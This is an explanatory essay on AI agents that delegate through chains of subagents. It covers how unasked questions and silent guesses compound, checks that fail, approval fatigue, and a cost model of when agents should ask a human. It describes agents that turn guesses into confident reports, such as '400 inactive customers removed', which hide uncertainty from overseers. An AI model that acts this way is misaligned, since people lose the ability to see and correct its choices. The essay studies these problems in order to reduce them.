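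In Xia and colleagues' study, telling one agent what the other had done recovered 82% of the runs. But *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) points out that agents work within seconds, so an agent has often written the conflicting code before a warning reaches it. Two subagents that each run one delete or archive command would leave even less time for a warning.

### When a guess becomes a fact

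The subagent has to decide whether the customer who returned the lamp is inactive. It guesses that a returned order doesn't count, puts everyone in that position on its list, and reports "400 inactive customers removed". The data agent passes this on. A month later, another agent calculates the return rate from the updated table and reports that returns have fallen. No agent misread its instructions, but the reported fall results from the subagent's guess about what counts as an order.

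*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) explains why later agents don't see the danger. An agent that receives only a finished result can't see that an earlier agent was unsure when producing it. The later agent may notice that something looks odd and make its own estimate of the risk, but it can't recover the alternatives that the earlier agent considered.

This kind of dependence differs from correlation because an early mistake makes later mistakes more likely. Suppose the first of the twenty guesses has a 5% chance of being wrong. Each of the other nineteen also has a 5% chance of being wrong if the first is right, but a 50% chance if the first is wrong.

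| How the twenty guesses are related | Chance that all are right | Average number wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36% | 1.0 |
| All right or all wrong together | 95% | 1.0 |
| A wrong first guess raises the error rate of the rest to 50% | 36% | 1.4 |

In the last row, the chance of a flawless job stays the same, since a flawless job requires the first guess to be right anyway. But the jobs that go wrong turn out worse, and a developer who tracks only the share of flawless jobs would miss this.

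Single models already show something like this in conversation. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports that models did worse when they proposed an answer before the user had given all the details, and suggests that this is because early answers contain assumptions that conflict with what the user says later. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reply in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models are capable enough, and attribute the problem to a gap between what users intend and what models take them to mean. Which explanation is right matters to anyone trying to fix the models, but it matters less for the customer subagent, which receives nothing further from the user.

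The clearest test of how an early misreading affects later steps is DiscoBench, a web search benchmark from *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026). It has 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, each requiring a series of smaller searches. An agent might have to identify a film, then its director, then a prize the director won. The researchers made the questions ambiguous at 463 points, for example by replacing a precise description with one that fits several films. An agent that picks the wrong film can carry out every later search correctly and still return the wrong prize. At any step, the agent can instead ask a simulated user, who has a clue that resolves the ambiguity.

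The best of eleven models answered 43.1% of the questions correctly when given no hint that they might be ambiguous. Five of the models scored 27 to 40 percentage points higher on unambiguous questions. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 57.0% of the steps but answered only 39.8% of the whole questions correctly. That gap alone doesn't prove that errors spread, because one isolated mistake is also enough to fail a whole question.

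On average, agents got an ambiguous step right 56.5% of the time when they guessed straight away, 93.4% when they searched and then asked, and only 51.9% when they searched repeatedly and then guessed. Tao and colleagues think repeated searching often means the model has already found several candidates, so these agents had probably noticed the ambiguity and still didn't ask.

The hardest questions have three ambiguous steps. If the steps were independent, an agent with a 56.5% success rate at each would get all three right 18% of the time, and an agent with a 93.4% rate would do so 81% of the time. The real advantage of asking may be smaller, because the agents chose when to ask and may have asked where the answer was easier to use. The simulated user also always had a clear factual answer, while a human may not have decided what to do with old customers.

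### How many failures come from not asking

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures in 1,642 recorded runs into fourteen types. One type, failure to ask for clarification, made up 6.8% of the failures. In these cases, an agent has unclear or incomplete information but doesn't ask for more.

The figure is a share of failures, so it leaves out every guess that turned out well and may seem low next to the studies in which agents almost never asked. It may also miss some harmful guesses. If a subagent deletes the old records without mentioning an alternative, the log shows an agent doing what its brief required.

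Later research has refined the categories of failure but hasn't settled how often guesses cause harm. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for one failure, since several causes may interact. An unasked question and a badly worded brief could both be labelled as causes of the same failure. The paper's examples all come from runs that ended in a wrong answer, so they can't show what share of guesses did any harm.

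### When every agent leans the same way

Agents trained on similar text tend to choose the reading that most people would have meant. This serves most users well, but it repeatedly fails the same people, those with unusual wishes.

Suppose the agents misjudge twenty borderline customers. If their errors fall evenly, they remove about ten customers they should have kept and keep about ten they should have removed, so the table ends up roughly the right size. If all the agents assume that a tidy table is a short one, they wrongly remove all twenty. The number of wrong guesses is the same, but every error now shortens the table, and the human may be someone who never throws anything away.

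Models from different companies can lean the same way. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions, counting errors as positive when the forecast was too high and negative when it was too low. The correlation between any two models' errors was 0.74 to 0.82, so the models usually missed on the same questions and in the same direction.

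Some of this agreement can arise without a common flaw. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models that both fail on hard questions will agree more often than chance, even if neither influences the other. A surprising event also makes every reasonable forecaster wrong in the same direction. The cause makes little difference for the customer records. If the human has unusual wishes, every agent that assumes the usual ones will be wrong in the same direction, just as forecasters are about a surprising event.

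### Control loss in firms

Economists studied a related problem long before there were AI agents. In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, Williamson (1967) argued that firm size is limited because every level of management loses part of what the level above intended. He called this *control loss*.

Let α be the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies, a number between 0 and 1. If α is the same at every level and there are n levels, the fraction that survives from top to bottom is

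A = αⁿ⁻¹

and the control loss is 1 − A. In *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) illustrate this with unequal levels. If 90% of the instructions reach the middle manager intact, and 95% of those reach the worker intact, the worker receives 85.5% of what the top manager wanted.

The customer chain has four levels, from the human to the subagent, so it has three handoffs. If each handoff preserves 90% of the intentions it receives, the subagent's work satisfies about 73% of the human's intentions. This differs from the 36% above, which was the chance that nothing went wrong, because a job can satisfy 73% of someone's intentions every time without ever being flawless.

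Williamson's model fits AI agents well in one respect, because he expected control loss even where everyone shares the superior's objectives. Part of his evidence came from experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people passed a story or a picture from one person to the next. After eighteen people had each copied the previous person's drawing, an owl had become a recognisable cat. People in such experiments could still be satisfied that they had kept everything important.

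The model also shows why flattening the chain is only a partial remedy. A hundred workers need three levels if each manager can handle ten subordinates, and four if each can handle five. An orchestrator could likewise skip the data agent and start every subagent itself. This would remove a handoff, but the orchestrator would have to write more briefs, and more subagents would work in parallel, each making its own guesses.

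Some economists rejected Williamson's conclusion. Marris and Mueller built a model in which effective monitoring lets an organisation grow without limit. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn object that this would require a copy to be more faithful than its original. Their objection is sound if each level has only the message from the level above. But in a chain of agents, the subagent may also be able to read the human's original instruction or the company's records, and use them to restore something that a distorted brief left out.

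Calvo and Wellisz argued that a firm faces no such limit if employees can't tell when someone is checking on them. Their argument addresses employees who slack off, but a hard-working subagent that is unsure what "remove" was supposed to mean wouldn't learn the answer from a surprise inspection.

### From faithful guesses to lost influence

Williamson worried about the size of firms. A similar argument raises the broader concern that people could lose influence over what agents do for them even if every agent does what it was told.

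1. Each agent carries out its instructions faithfully, as it understands them.
2. The instructions have gaps, and the agents fill many of them with silent guesses.
3. Together, these guesses settle a substantial part of the outcome.
4. The human sees the outcome but not the choices behind it, and so doesn't correct them.
5. Later work starts from that outcome, so the uncorrected choices accumulate.

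If all five are true, what happens depends less and less on what the human wants, although nobody disobeyed.

The first premise is generous to the agents, which strengthens the argument because the worry remains even if developers succeed in building obedient ones. The tests described earlier support the second well, since agents in them seldom asked about unclear instructions. How well the third holds depends on the job. One guess about deletion can matter far more than hundreds of guesses about capital letters in street names, which affect nothing anyone cares about.

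The fourth premise depends on what the agents report, so a good assumption log would weaken it. The fifth has the least evidence, because each experiment above ends after one task or conversation. Testing it would mean following the same person and agents for months to see whether the results drift away from what the person would have chosen.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a related case about society as a whole. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on human labour and thought. If AI systems replace that labour, people lose some of their influence over these institutions, and losing influence over one can weaken their influence over the others. The paper adds that this can happen even while each AI system "successfully follows the local specification of its goals".

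That last point supports the form of the argument about guesses, since it shows that obedience at each step doesn't guarantee a good result overall. But it doesn't supply the missing evidence, because Kulveit and colleagues write about competition and incentives that push people out of institutions, not about gaps in the instructions that agents give each other.

The two concerns overlap in small cases. A clerk who cleaned the customer table by hand might have known that the accounts department needed the old invoices, and would have kept them without being told. When agents take over the work, that knowledge is no longer available to make up for a missing instruction. But getting from one company's records to a society that people no longer control requires the rest of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, which is disputed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), for example, criticises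 such scenarios and notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress.

### Do errors cancel out?

When some guesses go too far and others not far enough, the errors in a long chain can balance out in the totals, provided they are independent. The customer table may end up the right size, but keeping one customer by mistake doesn't restore the records of another who was deleted by mistake. If the agents tend to err in the same direction, even the total will be off.

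Agents can cancel each other's errors by voting when they all answer the same question. In a delegation chain they mostly decide different things, so there is nothing to vote on. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) draws this distinction and argues that voting helps on short exercises, but errors tend to be carried forward in tasks that need many steps.

Some distortions do fade. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026) describes an experiment in which a coordinated set of social media comments shifted one agent's judgement. Over two handoffs, the shift shrank by 54% when the later agents couldn't see the comments. Those agents were forming opinions, and each could partly return to its own view. A subagent that inherits a table with 400 records missing can't correct the error this way, because it has no view of its own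 about what the table should contain.

### Can later checks catch them?

In theory, a good check helps a great deal. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) models a central agent that notices each error with a fixed probability d. Suppose the orchestrator catches and corrects half of the wrong guesses (d = 0.5). Each of the twenty guesses then has a 2.5% chance of staying wrong, down from 5%. The chance of a flawless job rises from 36% to 60%, and the average number of wrong guesses falls from 1 to 0.5.

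Kim, Gu and colleagues tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. Agents that worked independently amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 when a central agent checked their work. These factors describe errors in the records of the runs. They can't mean that final answers were wrong 17 times as often as a single agent's, because that would require a single agent to fail less than 6% of the time.

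Silent guesses are a problem because d may be close to zero. A checker that compares the deletion with the brief will find that the subagent was told to remove inactive customers and did so. To spot the problem, it has to compare the result with something else, such as the human's original request.

Late checks are weaker still. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) tested financial reports that passed from one agent to the next, with no agent seeing the source documents again. Without any check, 60.7% of the false claims survived to the end, and a check at the end reduced that only to 58.4%. The chance that an error would go undetected rose from 24.6% at the first handoff to 89.3% at the last. A wrong cost figure is easy to check against a company's accounts until an agent replaces it with a confident remark about weak profits. The paper studied invented facts rather than misread instructions,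 but a guess about the word "order" that ends up as a falling rate of returns disappears in much the same way.

Cemri and colleagues also found that many checking agents checked only superficially. When they added a check against the task's high-level objective, success rose by 15.6%. In the customer job, that would mean checking whether removing 400 people has anything to do with Friday's mailing, ideally before the command runs.

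### Can the human reject the result?

The human can always refuse what the agents deliver, which is a safeguard when the result is visible and reversible. For example, a person who opens the table and finds half the old customers missing can ask for the backup to be restored.

Jobs with at least one wrong guess have an average of about 1.6 wrong guesses out of twenty, so a human who rejects the whole result also discards about eighteen good choices. If the same agents then start again from the same instructions, they will probably make many of the same guesses.

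The human can help more by naming the guess that went wrong. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) reviews evidence that models struggle to correct their own errors unaided but can often fix an error when told where it is. Someone who reads only "400 inactive customers removed" can't point to the wrong guess, because the sentence doesn't show that "order" and "remove" each had a second reading.

In the extreme form of this problem, an organisation becomes what van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn call *uncontrollable*: its head can no longer act effectively because the information needed for a diagnosis is missing. They conclude from a simulation that every organisation eventually reaches this state, even in a stable environment. That is a sweeping conclusion to draw from a simulation, and the case of a customer table with a backup is far less extreme. But an approval given without that information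 isn't evidence that the human agreed with the choices.

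## What it costs to interrupt the human

Replying "archive" to the subagent's question takes the human a second or two, but the question costs them more than that.

### The parts of the cost

Suppose the human is working on next year's budget when a message appears: "Delete or archive inactive customers?" They have to notice it, work out what it refers to, decide and reply, and then find their place in the budget again. Each of these steps takes time and attention. The delay to the task is separate, and it can be long even when the human is at lunch and nobody has disturbed them.

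A human who reads messages once an hour loses their place in the budget less often, but the subagent waits longer for an answer.

Depth mainly makes it harder for the human to work out what a question refers to. If the orchestrator asks which subject line to use for the mailing, the human only has to remember their own request. But "Delete or archive?" comes from a subtask they never saw, so before they can answer sensibly, they have to learn what the data agent asked for, whom the list covers and what depends on the records. A deeper chain would add more briefs they haven't read.

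Two buttons marked "Delete" and "Archive" would save the human a few seconds of typing, but none of the reading needed to choose between them. A longer question could supply the background, but no single agent is well placed to write it, because the subagent has the findings from the table and the orchestrator has the record of what the human has already seen.

### Older studies of interrupted work

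Research on interrupting people at computers predates AI agents. In *If Not Now, When?*, Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) interrupted people at different moments during computer tasks and measured their performance, emotional state and attitude towards the interruption. Interruptions between parts of a task bothered people less than interruptions in the middle of a part.

In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) had people answer emails with and without interruptions. The interrupted people finished faster and did the work just as well, but they reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort. Measuring only completion time would have missed these effects.

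Discussions of AI agents often cite a much larger figure. In *The Human Is the New Bottleneck*, Danjou describes running five to twenty agents at once and cites a recovery time of more than twenty minutes from work by Gloria Mark, one of the researchers in the 2008 study. But he says people go through two other tasks before returning to the first, so at least some of that time is useful work. The figure also can't apply separately to each question if, as he imagines, a new one arrives every ninety seconds.

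### People who supervise many agents

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, agents working interactively with Anthropic employees worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

The researchers also interviewed 17 employees, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. One engineer described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". Fortin (2026), in *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time*, reports that another compared the work to looking after small children, who can sound as upset about an unopened juice box as about a cut finger. If every request looks equally urgent, people have to understand each one before they can decide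 which to answer first.

Accounts of the study differ on how long agents wait for people. *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* (Fortin and Business Today) reports that agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. But *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that this waiting accounts for 80% of the *delays* in sessions, which could be far less time. In a one-hour session with ten minutes of delays, that would be eight minutes of waiting rather than 48. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) supports the larger figure, reporting that agents spend more time waiting for people than working.

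Even the larger figure is a poor measure of the harm. Hochstein points out that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An agent that waits overnight with a question about next month's report may delay nothing important.

People also spend time managing the interruptions. Anthropic's staff have built tools to sort their agents' competing requests, and Business Today reports that "meta-work" rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Meta-work includes setting up, directing, and supervising agents, so agents' questions explain only part of the increase. Anthropic uses agents unusually heavily, and most companies may not have this problem yet.

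### How often Claude Code stops to ask

In the tests described earlier, agents seldom asked about unclear instructions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers ordinary use, with data from 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

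Anthropic also had Claude classify why Claude Code stopped. In 35% of cases it offered a choice between approaches, and in 13% it asked about a vague or incomplete request. A question like "Delete or archive?" could belong to either group. Another 12% were requests for missing passwords or access, and 11% were requests for approval. These percentages cover only the times Claude Code stopped, so they don't show how many unclear instructions it didn't ask about. Anthropic cautions that Claude may also ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

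New Claude Code users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Interrupting the agent is probably less disruptive for the human than answering a prompt, because they choose the moment and are already looking at the work. But if the agent guesses without saying so, they may not notice anything that would make them step in.

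### When answering becomes a habit

Frequent prompts can also make the human's answers worse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes *approval fatigue*, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* quotes an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. High approval rates don't prove that people aren't reading the prompts, because most of the commands are probably safe and a careful reader would approve those too.

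In an experiment, a research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less reason to be careful than people working on their own code. Anthropic also doesn't explain how the researchers chose when the dangerous prompt appeared. If people who click quickly were more likely to have seen 50 prompts before it appeared, fatigue may not account for the whole decline. And Anthropic published the results to support a product that replaces most prompts with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, such a low refusal rate makes it hard to treat a click on "approve" as proof that someone considered the action.

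People look more closely at some requests than others. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. But the difference between plans and single commands doesn't show that the form of the request makes people read it, because a plan usually contains more choices and so gives them more to disagree with.

A choice between deleting and archiving has no "approve" button, but a busy person can still pick the first option. Suppose the agents list their own best guess first, and it is right 70% of the time. Suppose too that a human who thinks about the question always answers correctly. If half of all answers are reflexes that pick the first option, then

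0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 70% = 85%

A reflexive answer to the question raises accuracy by 15 percentage points instead of the 30 a careful answer would bring. The agents also cannot tell the two apart, so they will treat either one as the human's choice.

An unnecessary question therefore has a cost beyond its own interruption if it makes the human less attentive to the next one.

### A model of agents that share one human

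*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, October 2026) presents a mathematical model of several agents that work for the same person. Each agent has its own task and lacks one piece of information. It can search existing records, ask the human, or do work that doesn't depend on the answer. An agent that has asked may keep searching, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer first.

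Time is divided into periods, each long enough for one search or one unit of other work. The human is available in some periods and answers at most one question in each. The table below lists the model's symbols, and its last column gives the values from the paper's first worked example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| w | Cost of each period in which the task is unfinished | 1 |
| c | Cost of one search | 0.1 |
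| κ | Cost of notifying the human of a question | Varies |
| η | Cost of the human's time in answering | 1 |
| a | Probability that the human is available in a given period | 0.5 |
| p | Probability that the records contain the answer | 0.6 |
| α | Probability that one search finds the answer if it is there | 0.5 |
| k | Number of searches that have failed so far | Counts up from 0 |

These costs cover most of the parts described above. κ covers noticing the question, and η covers working out what it refers to and answering it. The model has no separate cost for returning to other work, though one could include it in κ or η. The delay to the task depends on w.

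Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer at all. After k failures, the probability that the next search succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

Now take an agent that has finished all its other work and has sent its question, but finds the human unavailable. It should search again, instead of just waiting, if

q(k)(η + w/a) > c

The right side is the cost of one more search, and the left side is the expected saving from it. A successful search saves the human the effort of answering, η, and saves the task the rest of its wait. When the human is available in a fraction a of periods, the wait averages 1/a periods at a cost of w each, so the average cost of waiting is w/a. The agent multiplies the total saving by q(k), the probability that the search succeeds.

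In the example, the saving from a successful search is 1 + 1/0.5 = 3.

| Failed searches, k | Chance that the next one succeeds, q(k) | Expected saving, 3 × q(k) | More than 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.900 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.214 | 0.643 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.136 | 0.409 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.079 | 0.237 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.043 | 0.129 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.022 | 0.067 | No |

The agent should therefore give up searching after five failures and wait for the human.

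The cost of notification, κ, doesn't appear in the condition because the agent has already sent its question, but it does affect when the agent should ask. With the same numbers, Wang and colleagues find that the agent should ask at once if κ is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if κ is 3, and after three if κ is 8. When κ is low, the best plan is to ask immediately and keep searching while waiting for an answer.

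### Why an agent with other work should sometimes ask sooner

In the model, an agent with plenty of other work can have more reason to disturb the human than an agent with little other work.

In the paper's second example, one search shows whether the records contain the answer, and there is a 50% chance that they do. The costs w, κ and η are all 1, a search costs 0.1, and the human is available half the time.

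Suppose the agent has nothing else to do. If it searches first, it incurs a penalty of 1 for the period and 0.1 for the search. Half the time the search fails, and the agent then incurs another 1 for notifying the human, 1 for the answer and 2 for the average wait. The expected total is 1.1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.1. The same kind of calculation gives the other totals.

| The agent's situation | Search first | Ask at once |
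|---|---|---|
| Nothing else to do | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

If the agent has nothing else to do, it should search first. If it has one unit of other work, it should ask at once and do that work while the human answers, rather than spend a period searching. In the customer example, a data agent that still has hundreds of addresses to correct should send "delete or archive?" immediately and correct addresses until the reply comes.

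Asking at once is better overall but takes more of the human's time, because it raises the chance that the human has to answer from 50% to 75%. Other numbers give similar results. When Wang and colleagues allowed repeated searches, an extra unit of work raised the best number of human answers in at least 88% of the settings they tried. A developer who judges agents only by how few questions they ask could therefore end up with slower work and higher total costs.

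### Which question to answer first

Wang and colleagues prove that when several agents are waiting, answering the highest-scoring question first is not always optimal if each question's score depends only on its own task. This holds for any such score based on the question's urgency and the chance of finding the answer elsewhere.

The proof uses three tasks, which could be a mailing, an invoice and a trip. The mailing has a delay cost of 4 per period, and a search has a 75% chance of finding its answer. The invoice has a delay cost of 1, and a search has a 10% chance of finding its answer. The trip has a delay cost of 0.5, and only the human knows its answer. In this example, the human is always available and the search cost is very low. The table shows the expected total cost.

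| Tasks waiting | Human answers the mailing first | Human answers the invoice first |
|---|---|---|
| Mailing and invoice | 6.100 | 6.135 |
| Mailing, invoice and trip | 7.650 | 7.360 |

With only the mailing and the invoice to deal with, the human should answer the urgent mailing question first. If a trip is added, the human should answer the invoice question first, although nothing about the mailing or the invoice has changed. If the human starts with the mailing, the invoice and the trip will probably both still need answers afterwards. If the human starts with the invoice, the mailing agent will probably find its own answer in the meantime, which leaves the human free for the trip. Any score that always ranks the mailing and the invoice in the same order is therefore wrong in one of the two cases.

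An exact solution has to consider every combination of tasks, which soon becomes impractical, so Wang and colleagues propose an approximation, the *Pairwise Coordination Policy*. It works out the best plan for each task alone and for each pair of tasks sharing the human, and uses the difference as the penalty for sharing. Suppose two tasks have delay penalties of 4 and 1 per period, each need only one answer, and share a human who is available half the time. The human answers the less urgent question second, so that task waits two extra periods on average, and the penalty for sharing is 2.

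### How much the policy saves

Wang and colleagues compared their policy with simpler ones on 864 synthetic cases, each with three or four tasks. "Always ask" never searches and sends the most urgent question first. "Ask in random order" is the same except that it chooses the next question at random. "Search once, then ask" finishes the other work first, tries one search, and asks if the search fails. Another policy plans for each agent as if no other agent needed the human.

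| Policy | Average cost above the best possible | Average saving from using the pairwise policy instead |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise policy | 0.07% | – |
| Each agent as if it had the human to itself | 1.24% | 1.1% |
| Always ask | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 28.7% |
| Ask in random order | 58.8% | 30.6% |

A policy that properly weighs each task's own costs but ignores the other agents gets nearly all of the 18% to 31% savings over the three fixed rules. Coordination between agents becomes more valuable as they compete for the same person. With 48 tasks, the pairwise policy saved 12.1% compared with planning for each agent separately.

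The fixed rules fail in different situations. "Always ask" cost only 6.3% more than the best possible plan when the human was always available, but 60.1% more when they were available a quarter of the time. "Search once, then ask" did worst when the human was always available, because it delayed questions the human could have answered at once.

The researchers also ran a small test in which GPT-6.1 Sol carried out purchasing tasks in groups of four, with a scripted human. When the human was seldom available and searches were expensive, the pairwise policy cost 11.2% less on average than planning for each agent separately. The savings varied widely across the ten groups, but the average was close to the predicted 9.4%. When searches were still expensive but the human was always available, the two policies cost the same.

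### What the model assumes

In the model, every human answer is correct. Results from Anthropic's testers suggest that this assumption becomes less realistic as prompts increase in number. If each question makes the next answer less careful, the cost of asking is higher than κ and η together, and agents should search longer before asking.

An agent also never mistakes an outdated record for the answer when it searches. The controller has accurate advance estimates of how likely a search is to succeed and how often the human is available. Wang and colleagues tested what happens when these estimates are wrong. The average cost stayed within 0.74% of the best possible, but the worst single case was 10.3% above it.

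One central controller tracks every task and decides which agent searches, works or asks the person a question. An orchestrator could do this for its own subagents if they reported what information they were missing, but it would have no information about the questions the same person is getting from other products.

Agents in the model can't guess. Each task stays unfinished until a search or the human supplies the missing information, so we can't use the model to decide when guessing is better than asking. That would require a rule that also accounts for the consequences of a wrong guess.

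In the model, each task also has a single agent that can reach the human directly. In a delegation chain, a parent agent may know the answer, and relaying a question takes time and may garble it. The model's η is also the same for every answer, although a question from deep in a chain takes the human longer to understand. In the first worked example, raising η from 1 to 4 increases the saving from a successful search from 3 to 6. That justifies only one more search, because each failure roughly halves the chance that the next search will succeed.

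Questions from the same chain can also share background. A human who has just learned why an agent made a list of inactive customers could quickly answer a second question about whether a returned lamp counts as an order, but might have to reread everything if that question came a day later.

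## When a question should go all the way to the human

The human is the most likely to answer "delete or archive?" correctly, but asking them is also the most disruptive. Whether asking is worth the disruption depends mainly on how much damage a wrong answer would do.

### The value of an answer

In decision theory, the *value of information* is the benefit of learning something before acting. Gulati and colleagues trace the idea to Lindley (1956) and Howard (1966). *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI agents that can either question the user or commit to an action.

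Let b be the agent's beliefs about what the user wants, with a probability for each possible wish, and let V(b) be the expected result of the best action under those beliefs. If the agent asks a question q and hears the answer y, its beliefs change to b_y, and it may now prefer a different action. The value of the question is

VoI(q) = Σ p(y) V(b_y) − V(b)

where p(y) is the probability of the answer y and the sum covers all possible answers. The agent asks the question whose value exceeds its cost by the most, and acts if no question is worth its cost. A question has no value if the agent would do the same thing whatever the answer, however uncertain it is about that answer.

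The customer records allow a simpler version. Suppose every wrong reading causes the same loss L and the right reading causes none. If p is the agent's chance of being right after using some source, then

expected cost = asking cost + (1 − p) × L

The subagent should go past its parent to the human when

(p_human − p_parent) × L > extra cost of asking the human

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves a special case in which there is no parent agent and the human is always right. An agent that knows its true chance of being right should escalate whenever that chance is below 1 − c/L, where c is the human time that escalating takes and L is the time lost if the agent acts and is wrong. If c is 10 minutes, the threshold is 50% when L is 20 minutes and about 98% when L is 600.

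An instruction such as "ask if you are less than 90% sure" therefore can't suit both cases. Dong and colleagues compared their method with asking a fixed number of questions and with using a confidence threshold, in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. Their method needed no tuning, and it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

### Three options in minutes

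We can compare the subagent's options by measuring everything in minutes of people's time. Suppose its own guess is right 70% of the time, the parent's answer 75% and the human's answer 98%. The human is sometimes wrong because they may misunderstand the question or answer without thinking. A guess counts as zero minutes, a question to the parent as 0.1, and a question to the human as 10, including the time to get back to other work.

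| Option | Chance of being right | Asking cost | Expected cost if L = 20 | Expected cost if L = 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 70% | 0 | 6 | 180 |
| Ask the parent | 75% | 0.1 | 5.1 | 150.1 |
| Ask the human | 98% | 10 | 10.4 | 22 |

If the loss would be 20 minutes, which might mean sorting a list again, the subagent should ask its parent. If the loss would be 600 minutes, which might mean ten hours spent rebuilding deleted invoices, it should ask the human. Asking the human is better when 0.23 × L exceeds 9.9 minutes, where L is the loss in minutes, so the threshold is about 43 minutes. The subagent is equally uncertain in both cases, so it can't decide whom to ask from its uncertainty alone.

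A parent with more information raises this limit considerably. In the earlier example, the orchestrator that retained the human's remark about old invoices was right 95% of the time. If the question takes 0.2 minutes to reach that orchestrator, asking the human is better only when L is above about 327.

These asking costs leave out delay. If the mailing has to wait for the answer, the cost of waiting should be added.

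### Twenty small questions

Now give the agents twenty such questions, each with an L of 20. Taken one at a time, every question should go to a parent, at a total cost of 20 × 5.1 = 102 minutes. But the human could answer all of them in one sitting. If the interruption costs 10 minutes once and each answer takes 1 minute, the total is

10 + 20 × 1 + 20 × 0.02 × 20 = 38

The last term is the 8 minutes of expected loss from the human's own mistakes. The one-at-a-time rule goes wrong because it counts the whole interruption against every question. With these numbers, asking three questions together is enough to make the expected loss lower with the human than with the parent, although none of them would justify an interruption alone.

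A subagent can't discover this by itself, because the other nineteen questions are in other agents' contexts. The earlier model of agents that share one human also leaves it out, because it counts the full burden on the human for each answer.

The value of one question can also depend on the answers to others. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, built 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles or assigning staff, in which a human or simulated operator knew facts that were missing from the agent's records. Optimisation software calculated how much each fact mattered, measured as the loss that could still result from the safest plan if the agent didn't know the fact, as a fraction of the best achievable result.

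In one task, the agent planned door-to-door rides for two vehicles. The table shows two of the missing facts.

| Missing fact | Value if the agent knows none of the others | Value if it knows all the others |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00, not 11:40 | 0.353 | 0.007 |
| No ride may last more than 25 minutes | 0 | 0.141 |

An agent that valued each fact on its own would never ask about the ride limit, which matters only in combination with the other facts. In the customer job, by contrast, one answer could make other questions unnecessary. If the human replies that no customer should be removed from the table, the agents no longer need to know whether to delete or archive, or whether a returned lamp counts as an order.

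### Cases the comparison does not settle

The formula treats a prediction of the human's answer like any other answer. If an orchestrator is 99% sure of what the human would say, that is higher than the human's own 98%, so the formula would never send the question to the human, however large the loss. But if only the human may approve a deletion, an agent can't use a prediction of the human's answer as permission. The agents therefore have to establish who may decide before they apply the formula.

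Irreversible acts complicate the formula because the two mistakes lose different amounts of time. Suppose a wrong deletion loses 600 minutes and a wrong archive only 20, since someone can still delete the archived records later. If 70% of people would want an archive, archiving on a guess loses an expected 0.3 × 20 = 6 minutes, and deleting loses 0.7 × 600 = 420. Even a perfect answer could save only 6 minutes over archiving, which is less than the time lost to the interruption. A subagent with permission to archive should do so without asking.

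That conclusion depends on someone noticing a mistake. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares the value of asking a question with the value of acting and receiving the user's correction. Some actions end the task and bring no correction, so they lack the second kind of value. A reversible act has the same problem if the human never hears about it. If the company had promised to erase the records by a certain date, archiving them without telling anyone could do as much harm as wrongly deleting them.

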